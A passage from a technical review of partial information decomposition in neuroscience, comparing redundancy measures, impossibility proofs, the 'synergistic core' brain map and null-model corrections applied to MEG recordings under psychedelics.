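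The 800% error occurred in recordings from a macaque listening to natural sounds. Each session had about 43,000 trials, but they were divided among 399 sounds, leaving only about 108 trials for each. Synergy exceeded redundancy there too, but only before bias correction. Some synergy remained in all three sets of recordings even with the shuffling method, which tends to subtract too much, so the synergy was not purely an artefact.

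For smooth signals such as brain scans, researchers often assume that the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution, so they only need to estimate covariances. The bias in these estimates is negligible when each source is a single signal, but becomes a problem when each source is a group of many signals. With 20 brain regions in each group and 256 time points, Lorenz and colleagues found that the uncorrected synergy was about 35% higher than the corrected value.

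Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, had already proposed a correction for this case. They assumed that the part of the joint information available without combining the sources has the same proportional bias as the whole. Lorenz and colleagues found that this part has much less bias, and that the earlier correction could leave errors of 30–40% of the true joint information. Their method subtracts the average of two bias estimates, one from shuffled data and one from new samples drawn from the fitted distribution. Its errors were small when there were more than 12 times as many time points as signals in each group.

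These corrections address only errors from limited data. They do not determine which redundancy measure is right or separate a neuron's response to a tone from its response to licking.

### Whether the information reaches behaviour

A neuron's information about a sound can be unrelated to what the animal does. In 2017, Pica and colleagues used PID to define intersection information, the part of a neuron's information about a stimulus that is also information about the animal's choice. It is the smaller of two redundancies: the redundancy between the stimulus and the neuron with the choice as the target, and the redundancy between the neuron and the choice with the stimulus as the target.

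Intersection information cannot exceed the neuron's information about the stimulus, its information about the choice, or the mutual information between stimulus and choice. For example, suppose low and high tones are equally common and a mouse responds correctly to 75% of each. The tone and the choice then share 0.189 bits. A neuron whose activity perfectly distinguishes the tones carries 1 bit about the tone but at most 0.189 bits of intersection information.

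*Behavioural relevance of redundant and synergistic stimulus information between functionally connected neurons* used this measure to select its neurons. In the same 12 sessions, Lorenz found that intersection information was about 90% of a single neuron's information about the tone. That figure is probably higher than for auditory cortex in general, because the neurons were chosen for having significant intersection information.

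The gap grew when Lorenz used a decoder to combine more neurons. About 23 neurons would carry enough information about the tone to account for how well the mice performed, but it would take about 34 to carry enough intersection information. Both numbers are rough because they extend a fitted curve beyond the 20 neurons analysed in each session. Still, a researcher who measured only stimulus information would underestimate how many neurons the behaviour requires.

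Lorenz concludes from the growing gap that information relevant to behaviour is more redundant across neurons than other information about the tone. This is consistent with the claim in the 2023 study that redundancy is useful, but the result comes from the same neurons, so it is not a replication.

Intersection information is also only a statistical relationship. If another part of the brain identifies the tone, controls the lick and sends a copy of its signal to the auditory cortex, a neuron that receives the copy will have high intersection information, even though silencing it would not change the mouse's choice. To find out whether the animal uses the neuron's information, researchers have to alter the neuron's activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

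## One set of pyramidal cells, five decompositions: the dispute over redundancy

Most of the studies so far used one or two redundancy measures, so it is hard to tell how much their results depend on that choice. In *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022) applied five decompositions to the same recordings.

### Fifteen neurons and two injected currents

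Layer 5b pyramidal neurons are large cortical cells with two groups of fine dendrites, the branches that receive input. The basal dendrites feed directly into the cell body, which produces spikes. The apical dendrites are much further from the cell body, at the end of a long trunk. One hypothesis is that basal input drives the cell while apical input mainly amplifies its response.

The recordings came from an earlier experiment on 15 of these neurons in rat somatosensory cortex. The experimenters injected current into the cell body, as a stand-in for basal input, and into the apical dendrite, using 25 to 49 combinations of strengths per neuron. They repeated this while applying baclofen, a drug that mimics inhibitory input, to the apical dendrite. Kay and colleagues divided the recordings into 120-millisecond bins and sorted each current into four levels. The two currents were the sources,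 and the target was the neuron's spike count, grouped as 0, 1, or at least 2.

The table gives the medians without baclofen. BROJA appeared in earlier sections, and the other four measures are explained below.

| Share of joint information, % | BROJA | I_dep | I_ccs | I_pm | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to basal current | 49.7 | 51.9 | 47.7 | −27.8 | 18.5 |
| Unique to apical current | 0.7 | 10.3 | 6.7 | −67.8 | −24.2 |
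| Redundancy | 11.9 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 86.6 | 38.3 |
| Synergy | 38.6 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 112.4 | 65.1 |

Under BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, the basal current by itself provides about half of the information. I_pm and I_sx give at least three times as much redundancy, far more synergy, and large negative values for the apical current. Under I_pm, a typical neuron has more synergy than joint information, which Kay and colleagues say "seems nonsensical".

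The measures agreed more on how each neuron changed under baclofen. Synergy's share of the joint information fell significantly with all five, and the median fall ranged from 4.3 percentage points (I_sx) to 14.9 (BROJA). They still disagreed about redundancy, which fell with BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, rose with I_sx, and did not change significantly with I_pm.

The agreement on synergy is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, because synergy minus redundancy is the same under every measure. If this difference falls, every measure must show less synergy, more redundancy or both. With BROJA, synergy fell by 14.9 points and redundancy by 7.4, so the difference fell by 7.5. With I_sx, synergy fell by 4.3 points and redundancy rose by 2.7, so the difference fell by 7.0. These two results differ only because they were calculated from medians, and the difference between two medians need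 not equal the median difference.

### The two-bit copy

Much of the disagreement over redundancy goes back to one small example, the "two-bit copy". Two sources are independent fair bits, and the target consists of both. Each source gives 1 bit about the target and together they give 2, so the co-information is zero. Redundancy and synergy must therefore be equal, but they could both be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Neurons 1 and 3 in the imaginary recording of bars form a two-bit copy, with the picture as the target.

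I_min and minimum mutual information (MMI) give 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. BROJA gives 1 bit of unique information from each source and no redundancy or synergy.

Harder, Salge and Polani thought BROJA's answer was right, since one source reveals only the target's first bit and the other only its second. They proposed a general rule called the identity property. If the target is just the two sources side by side, redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero when they are independent.

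However, this argument depends on treating the target as a pair of bits. Liardi and colleagues point out that we could rename its four outcomes A, B, C and D, making the target a single variable with no first or second bit. Suppose the outcome is A. One source narrows the possibilities to A or B, and the other narrows them to A or C, so either source alone rules out D. Ruling out D raises the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/3, which provides log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits of information. This is exactly the redundancy under I_sx.

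The dispute is partly about what "the same information" means. It can mean that two sources reveal the same component of the target, or that they rule out the same possibilities. The sources in the two-bit copy share information only in the second sense.

### How the measures define redundancy

**BROJA** is named after the initials of its five authors, and it starts from unique information. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, give the definition as

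unique₁ = min over Q of I_Q(Y; X₁ | X₂)

Here Q ranges over every joint distribution that preserves each source's relationship with the target, but the relationship between the sources can vary. In the two-bit copy, the target determines both sources, so the only possible Q is the original distribution and the unique information is 1 bit.

The main argument for BROJA comes from decision theory. Suppose someone can observe only one source before choosing an action, and the reward depends on the action and the target. If adding noise to X₂ can reproduce X₁'s relationship with the target, X₁ never allows better decisions than X₂, so BROJA assigns X₁ no unique information. This is why BROJA counts all 0.311 bits that each input of an AND gate carries about the output as redundant.

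BROJA can give surprising results when sources are informative at different times. Suppose that on each trial one of two neurons, chosen at random, identifies which of two tones played, while the other stays silent. Each neuron gives half a bit about the tone, and together they give 1 bit. BROJA yields half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, because the two neurons have identical relationships with the tone. Yet they are never informative on the same trial, so each would naturally be credited with half a bit of unique information.

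BROJA's redundancy can also fall when the target includes more detail. For the AND gate, it is 0.311 bits if the target is the output, but zero if the target also includes both inputs. BROJA is defined only for two sources, although either can be a group of variables.

**MMI**, which takes the less informative source's information as the redundancy, is easy to compute and needs no model of how the sources are related. It is better justified when the variables are jointly Gaussian. Van Santen and colleagues, crediting Barrett, show that BROJA, I_min and MMI then coincide if the target is a single variable. However, MMI never assigns unique information to the less informative source, even when that source reveals something quite different from the other. It also gives the most synergy of any non-negative decomposition.

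**I_dep** compares the real data with simpler distributions that preserve only some of the dependencies between the variables. For two sources, it takes the larger of two quantities. One is the co-information of the most random distribution that preserves how each pair of variables is related. The other is the mutual information the sources would have if the target were the only link between them. Like BROJA, it never gives negative parts for two sources.

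**I_ccs** calculates, for each combination of source and target values, how much each source alone and the pair together raise or lower the log probability of that target value. It counts the overlap only if all of these changes and the overlap itself have the same sign. This rule is meant to count only changes in belief that the sources share. I_ccs works for more than two sources and gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy, but its parts can be negative.

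This happens with the two neurons that each identify a tone correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. When both are right, which is 81% of the time, each raises the log probability of the correct tone by 0.848 bits and the pair raises it by 0.982. The overlap is 2 × 0.848 − 0.982 = 0.714 bits. All other trials contribute nothing, because the signs of the changes and the overlap don't all match, so the redundancy is 0.81 × 0.714 = 0.578 bits. But a neuron's errors reduce its own average information to 0.531 bits. Its unique information is therefore 0.531 − 0.578 = −0.047 bits.

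**I_pm** and **I_sx** also work outcome by outcome. Finn and Lizier's I_pm splits a source's effect on the log probability of the target into two terms: how rare the source's value is overall, and how rare it is given the target. It takes the smaller value across the sources for each term separately:

redundancy = average of [minᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ) − minᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ | y)]

I_sx measures the shared knowledge described for the two-bit copy. It is the average change in the log probability of the actual target value on learning that "X₁ = x₁ or X₂ = x₂", where x₁ and x₂ are the actual source values. Both measures work with any number of sources. Proponents interpret their negative parts as misinformation, where a source makes the actual target value seem less likely.

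| Quantity, in bits | I_min and MMI | BROJA | I_dep | I_ccs | I_pm | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit copy: redundancy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Two-bit copy: unique, each source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.585 |
| Two-bit copy: synergy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Tone neurons: redundancy | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.578 | 0.816 | 0.588 |
| Tone neurons: unique, each source | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | −0.047 | −0.285 | −0.057 |
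| Tone neurons: synergy | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 | 0.258 | 0.496 | 0.269 |

I_pm redundancy can be positive even when one source carries no information about the target. If the target copies one source, a fair bit, and the other source is an unrelated coin flip, I_pm gives 1 bit of redundancy. The pyramidal cells may be a milder case. The apical current alone gave a median of 16.3% of the joint information, while the I_pm redundancy was 86.6%. Subtracting the redundancy from the apical current's information leaves about −70% as its unique information, close to the reported median of −67.8%.

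Kay and colleagues recommend BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs for data like theirs because the three give similar results that fit what researchers expect of these cells. They acknowledge that there seems to be no way to know the true values. The recommendation is sensible as a check for outliers, but researchers risk circular reasoning if they choose measures that match their expectations and then cite the results as support for those expectations.

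To identify apical amplification, Kay and colleagues look for cells in which the apical current has little or no unique information but synergy or redundancy is present. They find the strongest support with BROJA, but BROJA often gives the weaker source little unique information. Van Santen and colleagues computed BROJA redundancy for 800 random distributions. When the variables had two values each, the median was the highest redundancy possible, which leaves the weaker source with no unique information. With three values each, the median was 63% of the way from the lowest possible redundancy to the highest.

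### Requirements that cannot all hold

Several proofs show that no measure can have every property researchers have wanted.

Rauh and colleagues proved in 2014 that no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property while keeping every part non-negative. Their proof uses the three-source XOR example from the first section. Three parts of 1 bit each add up to more than the target's 2 bits, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower.

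Matthias and colleagues found that the proof needs less than this. The clash is between three requirements:

- No part is negative.
- Two independent sources have no redundancy about a target that consists of just those two sources.
- Renaming a variable's outcomes does not change the result.

These are incompatible for any number of sources from three upwards. With two sources they are compatible, and BROJA satisfies all of them.

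Matthias and colleagues also proved a conflict between requirements that does affect two sources. It replaces the requirement about independent sources with a chain rule for the target. Under this rule, which ordinary mutual information obeys, the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other part given the first. They showed that redundancy can't obey the rule if no term in the decomposition is negative and renaming outcomes makes no difference.

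The proof takes two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, as the sources. The target consists of X₁ and the XOR of the two bits. If we count redundancy about X₁ first, we find none, because X₂ gives no information about X₁. Once X₁ is known, the source X₁ gives no further information about the XOR, so the total redundancy is zero.

Now suppose we count redundancy about the XOR first. There is again none, because neither source alone gives any information about it. But once the XOR is known, either source determines X₁, which is 1 bit of redundancy. The total is now 1 bit, although we changed only the order of the target's two components.

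Two-source analyses therefore avoid the conflict over independent sources but not the one over the chain rule. This does not invalidate studies that used BROJA or I_min with two sources, because the parts of each decomposition are still non-negative and add up correctly. But researchers cannot assume that redundancy about a sound's pitch, plus redundancy about its loudness given the pitch, equals redundancy about the whole sound.

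Kay and colleagues compare measures that Matthias and colleagues also cover. These measures and I_min give up different requirements, but renaming doesn't affect any of them.

| Measure | Parts never negative | Chain rule for the target | No redundancy in the two-bit copy | Defined beyond two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I_min | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| BROJA | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| I_ccs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
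| I_pm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| I_sx | No | Yes | No | Yes |

For three or more sources, some researchers think the problem goes beyond the choice of requirements. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, compared the three-source XOR example with a larger system built from three separate XOR relationships. Under the usual axioms and the rule about independent sources, both systems have exactly three parts of 1 bit each. But the sources give 2 bits about the target in the original example and 3 bits in the larger system, so no fixed rule for which parts to add can give both totals.

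In 2026, Lyu and colleagues extended this from addition to any formula. They built two systems in which each bit of the target is available from one source alone or from the other two together. Both systems have the same three 1-bit parts, but the target holds 3 bits in the first system, where its bits are independent, and only 2 in the second, where one bit is the XOR of the other two. Therefore no formula can calculate the total from the parts alone.

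They describe this result as independent of any axioms, but it assumes that each bit of the target has its own part, even when the bits depend on one another. I_min violates that assumption, and its parts sum to the correct total for any number of sources. The proof is therefore a strong objection to the intuitive reading of the parts, but it doesn't show that every measure on the lattice is inconsistent.

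*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) adds another no-go result, in which two sources both gain access to a third. If no part of the decomposition is negative, the redundancy between the two sources should not fall when this happens. In the paper's counterexample, the redundancy measured by I_sx falls from 0.21 bits to zero. A measure that counts only what the two sources have exactly in common gives zero both before and after, but this is less than their co-information of 0.123 bits, so synergy is negative.

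### What to give up

Matthias and colleagues consider invariance under renaming the hardest requirement to give up, because our uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. They constructed a decomposition that keeps the chain rule and non-negative parts, but its results depend on the order in which the target's components are listed.

The chain rule is easier to give up, especially if a measure has a clear practical meaning, as BROJA does. The rule about independent sources is also open to dispute, for the reasons discussed in the two-bit copy example.

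Allowing negative parts is another option, but it does not preserve the chain rule by itself. The proof uses non-negativity only in two extreme cases: a source with no information about the target shares none, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. A measure that keeps the chain rule and is unaffected by renaming must violate one of these much weaker requirements.

I_sx violates the first of them. Suppose both inputs to an XOR gate are 0, and two people each see one input. Both know that at least one input is 0, which leaves three equally likely cases. The output is 0 in only one of them, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of the correct output from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy under I_sx is therefore −0.585 bits, even though neither input alone gives any information about the output. I_sx is a coherent measure of shared knowledge, but that is not what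 most neuroscientists mean when they call two neurons redundant.

A more radical option is to stop requiring the parts to add up to the mutual information. Lyu and colleagues do this for the case where the target is the three sources themselves. In the XOR example, they subtract one of the three 1-bit parts, which gives the correct total of 2 bits. Matthias and colleagues object that the parts then lose their meaning, because any information in one source is either available from the other source or not, so redundant and unique information should add up to all the information in that source.

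Since no measure has every desirable property, researchers could choose one to suit their question. BROJA fits if they want to know whether one neuron could replace another without ever making a decision worse, and I_sx fits if they want to know what two observers both know. Choosing this way is reasonable if they do it before they see the results. With the pyramidal cells, someone who chose afterwards could have reported that baclofen lowered redundancy, raised it or had no significant effect.

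### Results that need no redundancy measure

Van Santen and colleagues list several conclusions that do not depend on the choice of measure. These follow from the limits that the ordinary mutual informations set on any non-negative decomposition of two sources. There must be synergy if the co-information is negative and redundancy if it is positive. The more informative source must have unique information at least equal to the difference between the two sources' mutual informations with the target. If one source adds nothing to the other, or gives no information by itself, the upper and lower limits are equal and every non-negative measure gives the same answer.

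These limits explain much of the agreement and disagreement over the pyramidal cells. In all 15 neurons, with and without baclofen, the co-information was negative and the basal current was more informative than the apical one. Combined with Kay and colleagues' medians for the ordinary mutual informations, the limits give the following ranges.

| Share of joint information, % | Without baclofen | With baclofen |
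|---|---|---|
| Unique to basal current | 44.6 to 61.2 | 74.5 to 77.6 |
| Unique to apical current | 0 to 16.3 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Redundancy | 0 to 16.3 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Synergy | 26.9 to 38.8 | 13.6 to 22.4 |

The ranges do not overlap for synergy or for the basal current's unique information. Judging by the medians, baclofen lowered the share of synergy and raised the basal current's unique share under any non-negative measure. This fits the original experimenters' conclusion that inhibiting the apical dendrite shifts control of the cell towards the cell body. The ranges for redundancy do overlap, so whether it changed depends on the measure. The size of the apical current's unique share also depends on the measure, and so does the part of the case for apical amplification that rests on it.

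The limits do not apply to measures with negative parts, and they inherit the sampling bias of the mutual informations, which tends to inflate the lower limit on synergy. They can also be too wide to be useful. In the triadic system of shared and XOR bits, redundancy and synergy could each be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

With more than two sources, each lower limit is still valid for its own pair of sources or groups of sources, but the limits for different pairs may not be achievable together. Van Santen and colleagues tested random distributions with three and four sources. Depending on the type of distribution, 21% to 100% of them had no non-negative decomposition that gave every pair its lowest possible redundancy and synergy at once.

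## Human brain recordings: the synergistic core and the effect of psychedelics

The choice of redundancy measure also matters in recordings of whole human brains. Researchers have used information decomposition on these recordings to study which regions interact synergistically and whether a drug changes the amount of synergy.

Brain scanners record regions that each contain an enormous number of neurons. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen over seconds, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks magnetic fields over milliseconds. Participants often just lie still, with no stimulus or choice to use as the target, so researchers use the brain's next state instead. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* calls information about this next state "intrinsic", in contrast to the "extrinsic" information that links a stimulus to behaviour.

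### Past and future in sixteen parts

PID has only one target, so if the sources are the current states of two regions and the target is their joint next state, PID shows where the information comes from but not which region it reaches. Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, was designed to show both. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) sorts information into the same four types in both the past and the future, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. For example, information that is currently unique to one region becomes redundant if the other region copies it.

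The brain studies mostly use two of the sixteen terms. Persistent redundancy is information that each region carries on its own, both now and at the next step. Persistent synergy is information that only the regions' joint current state provides, and only about their joint next state.

Mediano and colleagues illustrate the difference with three systems of two binary regions. In each system, the joint current state gives 1 bit of information about the joint next state, and neither region's current state helps predict its own next state.

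| Rule for the next state | Where the 1 bit is now | Where it is next |
|---|---|---|
| Region 2 copies region 1, and region 1 is random | Unique to region 1 | Unique to region 2 |
| Region 1 becomes the XOR of both regions, and region 2 is random | Synergy | Unique to region 1 |
| Both regions are random, except that they keep matching or keep differing | Synergy | Synergy |

An older measure, whole-minus-sum integrated information, takes the total information the system's past provides about its future and subtracts the information each region's past provides about its own future. It equals 1 bit in all three systems, so it cannot distinguish them. It can also be negative. If two regions are always identical and each predicts its own next bit perfectly, the result is 1 − 2 = −1 bit, because the measure subtracts the same information twice.

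ΦID requires more assumptions than PID. Ordinary mutual information provides only nine of the equations needed to solve for the sixteen unknowns, one for each pairing of a current state with a next state, where each state can be that of region 1, region 2 or both. Six more equations come from ordinary PIDs, which already require a redundancy measure, and the sixteenth requires a definition of persistent redundancy. Mediano and colleagues use minimum mutual information (MMI) as the redundancy measure and extend it to two targets, defining persistent redundancy as the smallest of the four mutual informations between either region's current state and either region's next state.

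### The map of association cortex

In *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (2022), Luppi, Mediano and colleagues separated the synergistic and redundant interactions between regions of the human brain. They ranked the regions from lowest to highest by their persistent synergy with other regions, ranked them again by their persistent redundancy, and subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. A region ranked 90th out of 100 for synergy and 20th for redundancy would have a difference of +70.

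Redundancy dominated in sensory and motor regions. Redundant interactions mostly followed the brain's physical wiring and formed modules, which are groups of regions linked more strongly to each other than to regions outside the group. Synergy was highest in association cortex, which combines information from several senses and contributes to functions such as planning and memory. Synergistic interactions extended across several higher-order networks. Luppi and colleagues also found more synergy in humans than in macaques, and linked it to the parts of cortex that expanded most during human evolution.

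The evidence about cognition is indirect because it relies on a meta-analysis of which functions earlier studies had associated with each region. It shows that synergy is high in regions that tend to be involved in complex cognition, but not that synergy produces that cognition. An earlier abstract of *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* called synergistic interactions "the fundamental drivers of complex human cognition". Neuroskeptic (2020) described this as a bold claim in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?*. The published abstract says only that the interactions "support" complex cognition, which is closer to what the meta-analysis can show.

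Because the map ranks regions within the same brains, the ranks would not change if a redundancy measure inflated synergy by the same proportion everywhere. The map also does not appear to depend on one measure. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, cite it as a case where several measures gave qualitatively similar results, although Rosas, Bor and Mediano worked on both studies.

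It is less clear how well the map holds up in other people. Many later papers restate the finding without replicating it, including the review *Information decomposition and the informational architecture of the brain* (Luppi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024) and *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species*, which summarises it in a sentence. A stronger test would be for a separate team to compute the ranking in new participants with a measure other than MMI. Whether the map holds up also matters for interpretability, because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used it as the template for a similar core in language models.

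### Two regions that ignore each other

*Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) argues that MMI can find synergy where nothing is integrated. Suppose two unconnected regions each alternate between 0 and 1. Each region predicts its own next state perfectly, so studying them separately would capture all 2 bits of information. Varley compares this pair with two random regions that keep matching if they match and keep differing if they differ. In that system, all of the information depends on the two regions' combined state.

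Varley calculates synergy as the total information minus what the more informative region alone gives about the joint next state. The result is 1 bit for both the unconnected regions (2 − 1) and the other system (1 − 0). Both systems also have zero persistent redundancy, so a researcher who saw only the synergy and redundancy values could not tell the systems apart.

The unconnected regions have the same problem as the two-bit copy, with the regions' joint next state as the target. MMI again counts equal amounts of information as the same information.

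Varley's formula adds up all four parts that are synergistic in the past, whatever they become in the future. Persistent synergy, the quantity in the brain map, is only one of them, but the objection applies to it too. Solving all sixteen equations with MMI gives the unconnected regions 2 bits of persistent synergy, partly offset by four other parts of −1 bit each. For this pair, the problem is worse for persistent synergy than for Varley's total.

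Breaking the link between two regions can even increase MMI synergy. When the regions are always identical, either one predicts as much as both together, so synergy is zero. Replacing them with two independent regions that are just as predictable makes synergy positive.

To see whether this happens in real data, Varley sampled 1,000 pairs of regions from one person's functional MRI recordings. The null model shifted the two recordings in each pair relative to each other in time, which kept each region's own pattern over time but broke the relationship between the two. Whole-minus-sum integrated information then fell to zero in almost every pair. Synergy often rose, and the change was larger in pairs that had shared more information before the shift (r = 0.97). The total information from past to future also rose in about 37.5% of pairs.

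Varley also gives a general formula for the change in synergy, but the printed version must be wrong. It gives a fall of 1 bit for the two unconnected regions. These regions are already independent, so the null model should change nothing. The brain result does not depend on this formula, because Varley measured the change directly. But the data come from one person, and many pairs share a region, so the tiny reported p-values provide little information about how the result would vary between people.

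### How a map could arise without integration

A simple model shows why the objection matters for a map of regions. Suppose there are two regions, neither of which affects the other, and each region's next state is a fixed fraction of its current state plus Gaussian noise. The noise in the two regions can still be correlated, for example because a third region drives both. ΦID with MMI gives the following results.

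| Fraction of current state kept | Correlation between regions | Persistent redundancy, bits | Persistent synergy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 1.09 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

Whole-minus-sum integrated information is zero in all three cases. Yet persistent synergy is high when regions change slowly. As regions become more correlated, synergy falls and redundancy rises. If sensory regions correlated strongly with one another and association regions less strongly, this model would put the two groups at opposite ends of the ranking, even though no region combined information from any other. Ranking does not remove this problem, because slowness and correlation can differ between regions.

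This doesn't show that the synergistic core is an artefact. Real brain regions influence one another, and the similar results with other redundancy measures support the map. But a convincing test would compare the real map with simulated regions that have the same slowness and correlations but no influence on each other. Any difference between the two would be better evidence of integration than high persistent synergy alone.

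Varley thinks researchers should probably stop using MMI in its current form. One alternative is a version of I_sx for time series, which does distinguish the two toy systems but can produce negative parts. Another is to start from a definition of synergy instead of redundancy. Mediano and colleagues still used MMI in their 2025 paper, though they say ΦID does not require any particular measure. The objection therefore applies to the most common way of calculating ΦID, not to the idea of dividing information into sixteen parts.

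Varley acknowledges a possible defence of MMI, that the unconnected regions are synergistic in the sense that predicting their whole joint future requires observing both. But claims about "integrative" brain function need a stronger sense, in which observing the regions together reveals something that observing them separately does not. Rebbin, Down and colleagues (2025), including Varley, similarly warn in their review *Translating Measures onto Mechanisms* that researchers in the wider field often interpret synergy and redundancy as cognitive functions without enough argument for the connection. They call for tests that intervene on the brain.

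### When total information changes

Comparing two states of the same brain raises another problem, because the total information may differ between them. Liardi and colleagues illustrate this with a target that is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. Each source has a variance of 20, and their correlation is 0.5. Under MMI, raising the noise variance from 1 to 100 has the following effect.

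| Quantity | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Total information, bits | 2.00 | 0.101 |
| Redundancy, bits | 0.88 | 0.074 |
| Synergy, bits | 1.12 | 0.027 |
| Synergy, % of total | 56 | 26 |

The system switches from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy, although the sources and their weights have not changed. Dividing by the total does not correct for this, because synergy falls faster than the total. Changing the redundancy measure would not prevent the switch either, because the co-information, which is the same for every measure, goes from −0.25 to +0.05 bits.

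Liardi and colleagues found the same pattern in random Gaussian systems. They generated 10,000 systems with about 1.4 bits of total information and 10,000 with about 4.3 bits. Unique information dominated most of the first group, and synergy dominated the second. When there is little noise, the two sources together can determine the target almost exactly, so the total can grow without limit. Either source alone can provide only limited information, because the target also depends on the other source, so the extra information must be synergy.

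Their solution, Null Models for Information Theory (NuMIT), compares a real system with random systems that have the same total information:

1. Calculate the real system's total information and decompose it.
2. Generate a random system of the same type, and adjust it until its total information matches.
3. Decompose the random system, and repeat the process many times.
4. Report where each part of the real system falls among the random ones.

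If the real system has more synergy than 800 of 1,000 random systems, for example, its synergy score is 0.8. For Gaussian systems, the researchers draw random weights and covariances, then adjust the amount of noise to match the real system's total information. In their model of brain activity, each state is a weighted combination of the previous state plus noise. For this model they rescale the weights instead, because more noise would make the signal proportionally larger and leave the total information unchanged.

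In simulations, NuMIT scores generally stayed nearly constant as the noise changed, while raw values and percentages did not. But the scores can jump when one of the parts reaches zero. They also depend on which random systems researchers choose for comparison, so the meaning of a score of 0.8 depends on that choice.

### LSD, ketamine and psilocybin

Liardi and colleagues applied the method to existing MEG recordings of people at rest with their eyes closed. Fifteen people took LSD, 19 took ketamine and 14 took psilocybin, and each also had a placebo session. The researchers drew 1,000 random sets of ten regions from 90 brain regions and split each set into two groups of five. The two groups' current states were the sources, and the joint state of all ten regions 5 milliseconds later was the target. They averaged the results for each person and session.

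| Change from placebo, all three drugs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw amount | Fell | Fell |
| Percentage of total information | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| NuMIT score | Rose | Fell |

The fall in raw synergy therefore disappeared when synergy was divided by the total, and became a rise under the NuMIT correction. Redundancy fell both before and after that correction. Raw unique information also fell under all three drugs, as we would expect when the total shrinks.

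These results are consistent. Suppose a brain has 10 bits of total information on placebo, 6 of them synergistic, and 8 bits on the drug, 4.8 of them synergistic. The amount of synergy has fallen, but it is still 60% of the total. If a typical random system has 6 bits of synergy when its total is 10 bits but only 4.4 when its total is 8, the brain has moved from average to above average. Psychedelics lowered the amount of synergy, and increased it only relative to what we would expect from random systems with the same total information.

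The fall in total information is consistent with many earlier studies, which found that psychedelics make brain activity less predictable from its own past, meaning that its entropy rate rises. A higher entropy rate implies less information from past to future if the overall entropy stays the same, as a footnote to the 2024 preprint of *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* explains. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had reported the total information itself.

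Sampling bias probably explains little of the result. Each analysis used 20,000 time points (50 two-second stretches at 200 samples per second) for groups of five regions. Lorenz and colleagues found the 35% error with 256 time points and groups of 20.

Random networks may be a poor comparison for a brain. They draw the weights within and between regions from the same distribution, while real regions may depend much more on their own past. Liardi and colleagues therefore built a second set of null models from each participant's fitted weights, taken from both the drug and placebo sessions. The MMI results with these models were consistent with the original ones. Synergy scores also rose for all three drugs when the researchers used I_dep or I_ccs with random networks. These checks make the direction of the corrected result more credible, although the researchers did not test I_dep or I_ccs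 with the second set of null models.

Liardi and colleagues also claim that NuMIT makes different redundancy measures agree better about individual participants. For synergy under psilocybin, the correlation between the changes found with MMI and I_ccs was −0.44 using percentages and 0.79 using NuMIT. It rose from 0.07 to 0.69 for LSD and from 0.22 to 0.74 for ketamine. But they describe these per-drug analyses as follow-up illustrations. In their main analysis, which pooled the drugs, the correlation rose only from −0.10 to 0.11. The improvement was statistically significant, but 0.11 is still very weak agreement. NuMIT did not improve the agreement between MMI and I_dep for psilocybin (0.63 before, 0.58 after).

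The three drugs provide some replication, especially since ketamine acts on different receptors from LSD and psilocybin. However, all the recordings came from the same scanner in Cardiff, and the researchers processed them in the same way. The model also assumes that brain activity depends linearly on the previous time step alone. An independent MEG data set would test the result better than another redundancy measure applied to the same recordings.

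The correction also matters for the study of cortical slices exposed to DPT, where synergy fell too, along with the total transfer entropy into each neuron. The MEG results show that raw synergy can fall while synergy relative to systems with the same total rises, so we can't tell from the slice result whether the drug made the neurons' interactions less synergistic in that relative sense.

### Comparing brains, species and states

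Differences in total information are a smaller problem for the map than for comparisons between states, because the map compares regions recorded at the same time in the same people. They still matter, because pairs of slowly changing regions have more total information than pairs of quickly changing ones. The map best supports the finding that sensory regions largely duplicate one another's information, while association regions do so less. It is less certain that association regions also integrate more information, because persistent synergy under MMI can be high without any integration.

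The finding that humans have more synergy than macaques is more vulnerable to this problem. Recordings from two species can differ in noise, scanning conditions and how quickly the signals change, and each can alter total information. A higher total tends to raise synergy's share as well as its amount, so dividing by the total would not correct for this. The problem also affects reports that synergy falls when drugs cause people to lose consciousness. If total information also falls, raw synergy could fall even if synergy relative to matched systems stayed the same or rose, as happened with psychedelics.

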